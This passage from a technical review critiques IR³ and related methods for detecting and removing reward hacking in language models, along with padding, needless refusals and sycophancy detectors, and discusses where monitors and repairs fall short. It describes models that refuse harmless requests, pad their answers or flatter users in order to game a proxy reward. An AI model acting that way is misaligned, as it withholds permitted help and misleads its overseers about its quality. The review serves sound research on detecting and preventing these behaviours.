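A feature found in one ordinary response out of 10,000 is flagged if it appears in only 3 hacks out of 100. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are rare. If k were 32 and M were 16,384, the average feature would be active in 0.2 per cent of responses and would be flagged if it appeared in about 9 per cent of hacks. Beigi and colleagues add a penalty to keep features from becoming too rare, but as written it depends on a count of activations, which has no useful gradient, so it would not change the weights. The size of a feature's contribution also cancels out of the index, so a feature that adds 0.001 to the reward is flagged as readily as one that adds 1.

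The limit in the last row of the table can prevent widespread hacks from being flagged. Suppose half the autoencoder's training responses come from a model that pads half its answers. An on-or-off padding feature would then be active in at least a quarter of the data and could never be flagged, even if it appeared in every labelled hack. A feature whose strength varies can still be flagged if it is much stronger in hacks than in ordinary padded answers.

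Because the test requires H̄_i to be positive, it misses another kind of hack, in which the model avoids a penalty. Activations are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can only lower the reward. If a proxy penalises admissions of uncertainty, a model can raise its score by never admitting uncertainty. The uncertainty feature is then inactive in the hacked responses and contributes zero, so it fails the test. Beigi and colleagues exclude features with negative contributions because they take anything that lowers the reward of hacked responses to reflect legitimate alignment.

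They check the flags with a permutation test. For each feature, they typically draw 1,000 random sets of ordinary responses, each as large as the set of hacks, and compute the index on each set. The p-value is the share of random sets that score at least as high as the real hacks. Because they test many features at once, they control the expected share of false discoveries at 5 per cent.

This test adds little to the threshold. The average contribution in a random set of 100 responses has a standard deviation of σ_i/10, so an index of 2 is 20 of those standard deviations above the mean. The appendix gives a different final rule, which requires significance and a positive H̄_i but does not mention the threshold of 2. With 500 hacks, that rule would probably flag the feature with an index of 0.2 from the example. The paper doesn't make clear which rule produced its results.

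More importantly, the random sets come from the general population of responses, so the test shows only that the hacks differ from that population in some way. Needless refusals tend to follow prompts that sound dangerous, such as the one about killing a frozen process. A feature that responds to the word "kill" would pass the test easily, even though helpful answers to the same prompts would also activate it. Comparing hacked and honest responses to the same prompts would remove this problem.

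### What the flagged features detected

Beigi and colleagues tested the detector on padding, needless refusals and their synthetic set-up, in which the "gold" reward model replaces human judgement and the developers train on a weaker proxy. In this set-up, a response counts as a hack if it scores well on the proxy and badly on the gold model.

They flagged 22 features for padding. To describe each one, they asked GPT-4o to summarise what the 100 text spans that activated it most in the labelled hacks had in common. They grouped features with similar descriptions: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restating things, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padded lists. They flagged 19 features for refusals: seven for stock refusals, seven for deference and hedging, and five for phrases about safety.

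These descriptions are limited evidence of what the features detect, because GPT-4o received only hacked text. Given 100 passages from padded answers, it would probably describe padding whatever the feature responded to. Testing whether the feature is specific to padding would also require showing GPT-4o ordinary responses that activate it. It is also unclear how the method ranks spans, since the autoencoder works on one vector for the whole response.

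To detect hacks, Beigi and colleagues add up the contributions of the flagged features and C, and use the absolute value of the total as the score. They compare this score with the proxy reward and with a simple rule for each kind of hacking. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs. The last is the area under the precision-recall curve for the flagged part, which is roughly the flagged part's precision averaged over all levels of recall.

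| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Flagged part | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Needless refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The flagged part is clearly the best of the three scores, though for padding the length-based rule closes some of the gap. If these results hold up, a reward inferred from text alone provides information about hacking that the proxy score doesn't.

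The abstract makes a stronger claim, that IR³ identifies hacking features with over 90 per cent precision, and the introduction gives the same figure for hacked outputs. The detection table has no matching number. Measuring precision for features requires knowing independently which features encode hacking, and the paper describes no such check. Precision for outputs depends on the threshold and on how common hacks are in the test set, and the paper gives neither.

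Suppose the scores for padding follow two bell curves of equal width, with the reported AUROC of 0.88. A threshold that catches half the hacks would also flag 4.8 per cent of honest responses. If half the test set were hacks, 91 per cent of the flagged responses would be hacks. If 1 per cent were hacks, as might be more typical of a deployed model, the figure would be 9 per cent. The 90 per cent claim could therefore be true for one threshold on a balanced test set and still give a poor idea of how the detector would perform in use.

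The scores have two further problems, the term C and the absolute value. C includes the constant b, which the C-IRL loss does not determine, just as it does not determine prompt offsets. Suppose C is −2. An honest response with no flagged features then has an absolute score of 2, while a hacked response whose flagged features contribute 3 has an absolute score of 1 and looks more honest. The high AUROCs suggest that C did not have such a harmful value in these experiments, but there is no reason to include it. All the flagged features have positive weights, so summing their contributions would work without C or the absolute value.

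The other problem is that the table apparently pools responses to different prompts, although the reward's offset for each prompt is arbitrary. Part of that offset can pass through flagged features. If the network adds 5 to every answer about medicine through a feature for caveats, an honest medical answer will look worse than a padded recipe. The same offset will raise the AUROC if the hacks in the test set are mostly about medicine. Subtracting the baseline's average for each prompt, as with whole scores, would largely remove this effect.

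### What the labels contribute

IR³ reported features for padding when it received a set of padded answers, and features for refusal when it received a set of needless refusals. The labels therefore told it which kind of hacking to look for, although Beigi and colleagues say that it discovers these patterns "without being told what to look for". The division into families is new information. They also say that the flagged part generalises across kinds of hacking where simple rules fail, but they flagged a separate set of features for each kind, using examples of that kind. To test generalisation, they would need to flag features using padded answers and then use those features to detect a different kind of hacking.

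The method needs labelled hacks, which limits its use against unanticipated ones, as the paper acknowledges. The paper defines the labelled hacks as misbehaving responses with a high proxy reward, but it also assumes that the auditor has no access to the proxy. An outside auditor would therefore have to label responses by behaviour alone and could not confirm that their proxy reward was high.

The scorecard may still help someone who has no labels. She could rank features by how much more they contribute to the trained model's responses than to the baseline's, then read examples of the top few dozen to see what training had rewarded most and judge which features looked wrong. Beigi and colleagues do not test this use, although it is closer to an audit for unknown flaws than the use they do test.

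### Comparing the features with an ordinary classifier

Neither the proxy score nor the simple rules used labelled hacks, so the detection table does not show whether inverse reinforcement learning helped or the labels alone account for the results. The flagged part is in effect a simple classifier that uses the labels to select features and takes their weights from the reward network's final layer. The missing comparison is with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels, with either the text or the reward network's hidden layer as input.

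There is reason to think such a classifier would do well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression trained directly on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder design reached about 0.88. *SynthSAEBench* reports that this agrees with findings on real language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). But the benchmark's classifiers were trained on over a million labelled activations, and an auditor with 200 labelled hacks might do better with a method that only has to choose among ready-made features.

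*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead trains a classifier directly. The classifier is a small network that uses a reward model's internal representations to estimate whether a response is genuine or exploitative. A second model searches for responses that exploit the reward model, and these serve as the bad examples. Since many of the second model's high-scoring responses are good, the method aims to label as exploitative only those whose reward seems to come from something other than what people preferred in the training comparisons. The method reduces the need for an auditor to know the hacks in advance, but it requires access to the reward model.

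In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) combined the two approaches on three language models with seven to eight billion parameters each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both copies and used logistic regression on the resulting features to estimate the probability that each token came from the reward-hacking copy. A response counts as a hack if this probability, averaged over its tokens and the monitored layers, is at least 0.5.

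They then tested the monitor on copies that weren't used to train it, each trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data. Its F1 against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers was 0.76 to 0.95 for these copies and 0.78 to 0.96 for the copies trained only on hacks. The monitor may have succeeded partly by recognising the style of the fine-tuning data, since its training labels recorded which copy wrote each response, not whether the response was a hack. The main experiments also don't include a classifier on the raw activations, so they don't show whether the autoencoder improved detection.

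If an ordinary classifier matched IR³'s AUROC, the detection results would not be evidence that inferring a reward is a better way to find hacks. IR³ could still be worthwhile because, unlike a classifier, it splits the reward into parts that a developer can remove before retraining.

### Autoencoders in other reward models

Several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models without inverse reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset to look for safety-related features in an existing reward model, and keeps the features with the highest relevance ratings. A developer who has the proxy could use either method and avoid the errors that C-IRL introduces.

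The closest precursor to the IR³ procedure is *Causal Reward Adjustment*, by Song, Song and colleagues (2025). They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. In their example, the reward model gives a score of 0.973 to a step containing the condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. They trained autoencoders on the reward model's layers, labelled wrong steps with high scores as hacks, and looked for features whose activations differed between hacks and all other steps.

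Song and colleagues divide the difference in means by its standard error, whereas IR³ divides it by the spread of individual responses. Each rule can flag features that the other misses. IR³ flags an on-or-off feature that appears in 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases and 7 of 100 hacks, because its index is 2.2, but the feature's t-statistic is about 2.7, below their threshold of 4. The earlier feature with an index of 0.2 would have a t-statistic of about 4.5 with 500 hacks, so their rule would flag it despite the small difference.

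Song and colleagues also checked that their features affected the score. They replaced each suspect feature's activation with a range of typical values and averaged the resulting scores, which lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and left normal steps nearly unchanged. Doing the same to arbitrary features had almost no effect. This control is useful but weak, since an arbitrary feature is probably inactive on most steps anyway. Features that are active as often as the suspect ones would be a fairer comparison. Using the adjusted scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on the MATH benchmark and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. IR³'s detection test has no control with random features, but scoring responses with 22 unflagged features would be an easy way to add one.

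Features aren't always as clear-cut as the families that Beigi and colleagues report. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activation differs between two classes of solutions. The differences are only about 0.1 and are spread over many features. The paper examines two features closely. One responds to mathematical symbols. The other seems to respond to words about procedure and evaluation, but it also responds to common function words, and the paper calls this interpretation suggestive. The paper doesn't claim that either feature causes good reasoning.

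### Whether the same features would appear again

An auditor who reports 22 padding features would want to find roughly the same ones after retraining the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features reappeared. Autoencoders with a top-k rule, like the one in IR³, were less consistent than an older design that uses a penalty to keep activations small. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a list of the features the network really uses.

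Such comparisons need a rule for when two features count as the same. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in comparing the features' directions by cosine similarity, and looks for pairs above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a sparse autoencoder's good performance does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

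*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines which features fail to reappear from one run to the next. The stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones have little individual effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. The hacking index flags rare features most easily, regardless of how much they contribute to the reward, so many of the features it flags may not appear in another run.

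The same study found that groups of unstable features often cover the same small region of the activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. The sum of the flagged contributions could therefore be fairly stable even if the individual features are not. Beigi and colleagues could test this by training several autoencoders on one reward network and correlating the resulting sums. They report only one set of feature counts and detection scores, with no measure of variation.

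### Detecting hacks as outliers

Another approach needs no labelled hacks and looks for responses unlike the baseline's. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with a noisy bottleneck to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The bottleneck represents each response as a point. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimised, because they were too cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves, mostly lay far from the baseline's responses.

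To measure this, they group the trained model's responses into clusters with a standard algorithm. For each cluster C_i, they find the distance d_i from its centre to the nearest baseline response, and then compute

CSI = Σ_i |C_i| · d_i,

where |C_i| is the number of responses in the cluster and CSI stands for Cluster Separation Index. If 900 responses form a cluster at distance 0.1 and 100 form one at distance 5, the index is 90 + 500 = 590, and most of it comes from the small, distant cluster. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, which would have told the developers when to stop. The index describes a whole set of responses, however, and does not say which ones are hacks.

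Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a test for single responses. They compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the baseline's points, and measure how far a new point s lies from them by the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to the baseline's normal variation. A shift of 0.5 is only half a standard deviation in a direction where the baseline's standard deviation is 1, but five standard deviations in a direction where the baseline's is 0.1. If the baseline's points follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, and the method flags any response whose D² is so large that baseline responses would reach it less than 1 per cent of the time. The share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is.

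The researchers tested this with four language models and fifteen datasets, again using GPT-4 to identify hacks. In the main paper's plots, hacked responses form a group well away from both the baseline's responses and the trained model's normal ones. The groups overlapped heavily under ordinary straight-line distance, which raises some doubt about the 2024 index because it uses the same measure.

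Unlike IR³, this method could detect a kind of hacking nobody had thought of. But it works only inside InfoRM's own reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the hidden layer of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacks. Someone auditing a model after training would therefore first have to train an InfoRM reward model on suitable preference data.

Outliers are also not always hacks, since a model that had learned a useful new skill would produce them too. And in the earlier three-response example, the baseline already padded half its answers, so a model that padded even more would produce no outliers, while C-IRL would still find the higher reward for padding. Beigi and colleagues include InfoRM among the training methods they compare with their repairs, but leave it out of their detection test, so their paper does not show whether InfoRM or C-IRL detects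 hacks better.

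## Retraining experiments that remove the reward for hacking

A developer who has split the reconstructed reward into a clean part and a flagged part can retrain the model without the flagged part. Beigi and colleagues propose four methods for this, labeled A to D. Each adjusts the weights of the trained model, which has already learned the hacks. C-IRL needs only samples, but these methods require access to the model's weights.

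### The four repairs

Method A trains on the clean part alone. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R̂_clean(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_E).

The KL penalty now charges for moving away from the trained model, not the baseline. Method B keeps this penalty but replaces R̂_clean with

R̂_clean(x, y) − η · R̂_hack(x, y),

where R̂_hack is the flagged part and η is a positive number. The model now loses reward whenever a flagged feature is active.

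Suppose a padded answer gets 1.1 from clean features and 1.2 from flagged ones, while a concise answer gets 1.3 and 0.1. The constant C, which Beigi and colleagues include in the flagged part, is 0.5.

| Response | Clean features | Flagged features | Whole reward | Method A | Method B (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| Concise | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

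The whole reward scores the padded answer 0.9 higher than the concise one. Method A scores the concise answer 0.2 higher, and method B scores it 1.3 higher. If the clean scores were equal, method A would score the two answers equally, but method B would still score the concise one 1.1 higher.

Method C maximises the average clean part subject to a cap:

E[R̂_hack(x, y)] ≤ ε,

where ε is typically 10 to 20 per cent of the trained model's average flagged part. To enforce the cap, training subtracts λ times the flagged part, as in method B, and keeps adjusting λ:

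λ ← max(0, λ + α · (E[R̂_hack] − ε)),

where α is a step size. The charge grows while the average is above the cap and shrinks when it is below, so the developer doesn't have to choose η by hand. But a cap on the average can leave rare, severe hacks in place. An average of 0.3 could mean that 3 per cent of responses have a flagged part of 10 and the rest have none.

Method D uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses from the trained model and picks the one with the highest method B score, with η set to 1. It adds that response to a fine-tuning set if the flagged part is small enough. The method depends on the trained model sometimes behaving well. If the model pads 90 per cent of its answers to a prompt, 16 samples will include at least one unpadded answer 81 per cent of the time, but this falls to 15 per cent if it pads 99 per cent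 of them.

For a model with seven billion parameters, methods A to C take about 20 to 50 GPU-hours on A100s, and method D takes 5 to 10. The main text says method D uses half as much compute as the others, but based on these figures, it appears to use a quarter or less.

### How much of the original training remains

Using the trained model as the reference point for the KL penalty has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. At the optimum, methods A and B multiply the trained model's probabilities by exp(score/β) and rescale. If the C-IRL reward is accurate, the trained model's probabilities are already the baseline's multiplied by exp(R̂_clean + R̂_hack) and rescaled. Together these give

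log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = (1 + 1/β) · R̂_clean + (1 − η/β) · R̂_hack + a constant for each prompt,

with η = 0 for method A.

Method A therefore leaves the flagged part at its original weight of 1. Two answers that differ only in padding keep the same relative odds as in the hacked model, so padding becomes rarer only where it comes with a lower clean score. Method B cancels the flagged part if η equals β. Beigi and colleagues start β at 0.1 and do not give η for method B. If η were 1, as in method D, the weight would be −9. The repaired model would then avoid padding nine times as strongly as the hacked one had favoured it, and might leave out caveats that readers need.

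A simpler repair would be to train the baseline on the clean part with β set to 1. In theory, this keeps the clean part at its original strength and removes the flagged part completely, but the paper doesn't include it.

### Results against other remedies

Beigi and colleagues compared the repairs with ordinary training on the proxy, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested five existing remedies: a KL penalty with β set to 0.02; PPO clipping, which limits the size of each update; reward clipping, which limits extreme scores; a length penalty, which reduces the reward for long answers; and InfoRM, the reward model with a noisy bottleneck.

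In the synthetic set-up, the retraining experiments measured the gold reward and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. For padding, they measured how often a response was longer and worse than an alternative, and how often the model won comparisons between answers of matched length. For refusals, they used separate sets of benign and harmful prompts.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Longer and worse | Length-matched wins | Benign refusals | Harmful refusals |
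|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| PPO clipping | 3.68 | 1.55 | 0.38 | 52.5% | 20.1% | 89.5% |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 53.8% | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
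| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Method B raises the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38. The proxy score, which is the gold reward plus the gap, falls from 5.38 to 4.79. The other three repairs also end with proxy scores of about 4.8, lower than those of any existing remedy. A successful repair should change the scores in this way, with the model losing proxy reward it had earned by hacking and gaining gold reward.

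The refusal results are the most persuasive. A model could turn down fewer harmless requests by refusing less of everything, but the repaired models still refused 90 to 91 per cent of harmful ones. The rise from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent probably means little, because the table has no error margins and, with 500 test prompts, the standard error of each figure would be about 1.3 points.

The text ranks method D last of the four for padding, but the table gives it the highest length-matched win rate, 71.8 per cent, while marking method C's 68.5 in bold as the best. A misprint seems likely, since 61.8 would fit the text and method D's other results. If 71.8 is correct, the repair that needed the fewest resources was the best on this measure. That is conceivable, because Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that choosing the best of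 several samples came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while PPO fell well short.

The abstract also claims that the repairs keep the model's capabilities within 3 per cent of the original. But the paper gives general knowledge and mathematics scores only for the models in forward verification, which trained on the whole reconstructed reward. The claim about the repaired models therefore has no direct support.

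Another problem with Method C's cap is that it depends on C, which the C-IRL loss does not determine. Suppose flagged features contribute 1.5 on average in the trained model and the developer sets the cap at 15 per cent of the average flagged part.

| C | Average flagged part | Cap | What the cap allows from flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.225, or 15% of the original |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | Nothing, and even zero is too much |
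| −1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 1.075, or 72% of the original |

In the second row, no model can satisfy the cap, so λ would grow without bound. Method D's threshold has the same problem. Leaving C out of the flagged part would fix both.

The labels also give the repairs an advantage over the competing methods, which didn't use them in this test or in the detection test. Beigi and colleagues chose the flagged features using examples of a known kind of hack, then judged success by whether that kind became rarer. In the synthetic set-up, the same gold model labels the hacks and grades the repaired model. A fairer comparison would be with a method that trains an ordinary classifier on the same labels and subtracts its score from the proxy reward. Beigi and colleagues also don't test whether a repair makes other hacks more common, such as whether a model that has stopped padding its answers starts to flatter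 its users.

### Whether the clean part can be hacked

The clean part is also a learned reward, so a model trained on it can exploit its errors too. A padding feature whose hacking index falls just below the threshold remains in the clean part. The autoencoder's top-k rule may also be exploitable, since text that strongly activates k harmless features would push a padding feature out of the sum, however padded the text is. Method B doesn't prevent either problem. Flagged features can't contribute less than zero, so once they are inactive, further training can only raise the clean part.

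Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of failure develops, using a gold reward model. They fitted the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning with the formula

d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀),

and a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, it reaches 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and is back to zero at 148. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, KL regularisation may therefore have worked mainly by stopping the model from moving as far.

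Beigi and colleagues report only one gold reward per method. Ordinary PPO may have reached a higher gold reward earlier in its run. If so, restoring a saved copy from that point would have repaired the model with little extra work. These single values also don't show whether the repaired models were still improving or had passed their peak gold reward.

More recent results show how much timing can matter. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate benchmark. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge climbed to 72 per cent.

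Yang and colleagues then removed a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. When they dropped about half the criteria in a similar experiment on science questions, the fall from the peak was 16.4 points instead of 21.5. A developer using IR³ could likewise drop random features from the clean part at each step, which might slow the exploitation of any single bad feature but probably wouldn't stop it.

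Removing one known exploit may not help with the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, and found that a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

However, an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the reward does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they give extra reward to behaviour the model can easily produce more of.

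Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the shortfall from training on an imperfect reward grows with the size of its errors and as the KL penalty weakens. One of their formulas would let a developer check a repair before paying for it. If training starts from a policy π_s and reaches the optimum for a reward r, the change in any other reward r′ for a given prompt is

Cov(r′, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)]),

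where both the covariance and the average are over responses from π_s. The developer could sample responses from the hacked model, score them with the clean part (r), and have people rate their quality (r′). A negative result would warn that method A is likely to make the model worse. With a small β, though, a few responses would dominate the estimate, so she would need many samples.

The amount of data also limits how hard a developer can usefully optimise a learned reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

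σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 50,000 comparisons and p at 1, the second limit is 11.5 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3. In their experiments, a gain proportional to the square root of log M fitted the results well.

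C-IRL's data don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the choice of responses depends on the reward. As a rough guide, though, the limit is close to the 9 nats that already separate Beigi and colleagues' trained model from its baseline on a 200-token response. A repair that moves the model much further could easily go beyond what the data support.

A developer could also repeat the cycle by looking for new hacks in the repaired model and fitting a new reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

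### Building the reward before training

Inverse reinforcement learning can also supply the training reward from the start. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025), Cheng, Ma and colleagues had a model write its own refusals to 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories. For each category, they fitted a reward that scores these refusals above the model's usual responses. They then trained the model on these rewards using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Their full method also weights prompts by how much the model's response differs from the example refusal and how clearly the reward separates the two.

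| Training | StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject, Qwen-2-7B | Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an ordinary reward | 0.81 | 0.52 | 82.4% |
| GRPO with inferred rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 | 87.1% |
| Inferred rewards and weighting | 0.94 | 0.88 | 88.1% |

StrongReject measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For Qwen-2-7B, most of the improvement came from the weighting. The contribution of inverse reinforcement learning is uncertain even in the second row, because the ordinary GRPO run used different training data.

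Cheng and colleagues were trying to make models safer and did not test for reward hacking. Since every example is a refusal, their rewards could easily teach the model to refuse too much, but they give no refusal rate for harmless prompts. Some of the examples are also poor. One responds to the claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children by citing a language barrier and calling the statement off-topic. A reward fitted to such examples may give credit for any refusal, whatever the reason.

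### Limiting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, leave the flawed reward as it is and restrict how it can change the model. They first train briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which each weight matrix changes. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

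U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the columns of U are the top few of these directions and Λ gives more weight to those in which the matrix changed most. This removes any part of the update that lies outside those directions.

They tested this on a three-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and removed the loophole to measure the true reward. One rival method was gradient regularisation, which *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes for steering training towards regions where the reward is more accurate.

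| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These large differences may partly reflect when the measurements stopped. Deng and colleagues say that the versions with five and ten directions avoided hacking until step 200. Judging by their batch settings, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column was probably measured just before that point. With one direction, the proxy reward did not level off near its maximum during all 400 steps, whereas in ordinary training it did so within about 50. The experiment also has no control with random directions, which would show whether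 the clean examples matter or any equally tight restriction would work.

Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. Their method needs clean examples of the task but no labelled hacks, so a developer could use it without knowing what form the hacking will take. But the developer would have to apply it during the original training, whereas IR³ is meant for models that have already learned to hack.

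## Evidence from models whose training reward is unknown

In the recovery experiments, the researchers always knew the proxy reward. None of the studies described so far applied inverse reinforcement learning to a commercial chatbot or coding agent to look for hacking. They therefore do not show whether the method can find a flaw in a reward the auditor has never seen, when another organisation trained the model.

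Two other lines of research cover parts of this problem. One infers how commercial models weigh competing values but does not test for reward hacking. The other infers rewards from agents that act over many steps, but those agents did their tasks without hacking.

### How commercial models weigh honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a formula that psychologists had fitted to people's polite remarks. A speaker has to comment on something the listener has made, such as a cake, and privately rates it from one to five stars. The probability that the speaker makes remark u about a cake with rating s is proportional to

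exp(α · [ω_inf · U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)]).

U_inf is the log probability that the listener infers the true rating, and U_soc is the average rating the listener infers. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the impression the speaker wants to give, which φ describes on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). The three ω's are the weights on these aims, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best remark.

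In a simple example, a cake deserves one star and the speaker can say only "terrible" or "not amazing". After "terrible", the listener infers one star with probability 0.8 and 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability of one star is 0.3 and the average is 2.3 stars. If the third aim is left out and α is 4, a speaker with a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness will say "terrible" 81 per cent of the time. Swapping the weights lowers this to 13 per cent. Murthy and colleagues work backwards, using how often a model picks each of eight remarks to estimate the weights that best explain its choices.

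They applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With no special instructions, models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that did not, meaning they put more weight on appearing informative. However, OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models were not the same models as their non-reasoning ones, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its inferred weights in the expected direction, and more sharply than the same instruction shifted people's.

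The result closest to an audit concerns sycophancy, or flattering users at the expense of the truth. Murthy and colleagues predicted that a sycophantic model would have a low φ and a high ω_pre, but low weights on actually informing or pleasing the listener. They found this pattern when they prompted models to make people feel good, but this doesn't show that the formula can detect flattery produced by training. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing it on models trained to flatter.

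They also followed eight open models through preference training, using two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the dataset or the method did. The reward model used in half of the runs was trained on parts of both datasets, which may have made the datasets look more alike than they are.

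An auditor could use this approach with only a model's text output and no baseline model. The weights also have the same meaning for every model, unlike features from a sparse autoencoder. But someone has to specify the possible aims in the formula first. If a model had learned to prefer remarks for some other reason, the fit would still represent that preference as a mixture of honesty, kindness and appearance. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, and Murthy and colleagues had technical problems when they tried to extend it to freely written text.

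### Rewards written as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the inferred reward as a Python program. Their method has three steps:

1. Show the language model some expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, and ask for programs that score the expert's situations higher.
2. Pick the better programs and ask the language model to revise them, showing it situations that each program scored badly. Keep the best versions and repeat.
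3. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, and return to step 2.

The third step partly defends against a hackable reconstruction, because an agent that exploits a mistake in the program supplies the examples needed to correct it.

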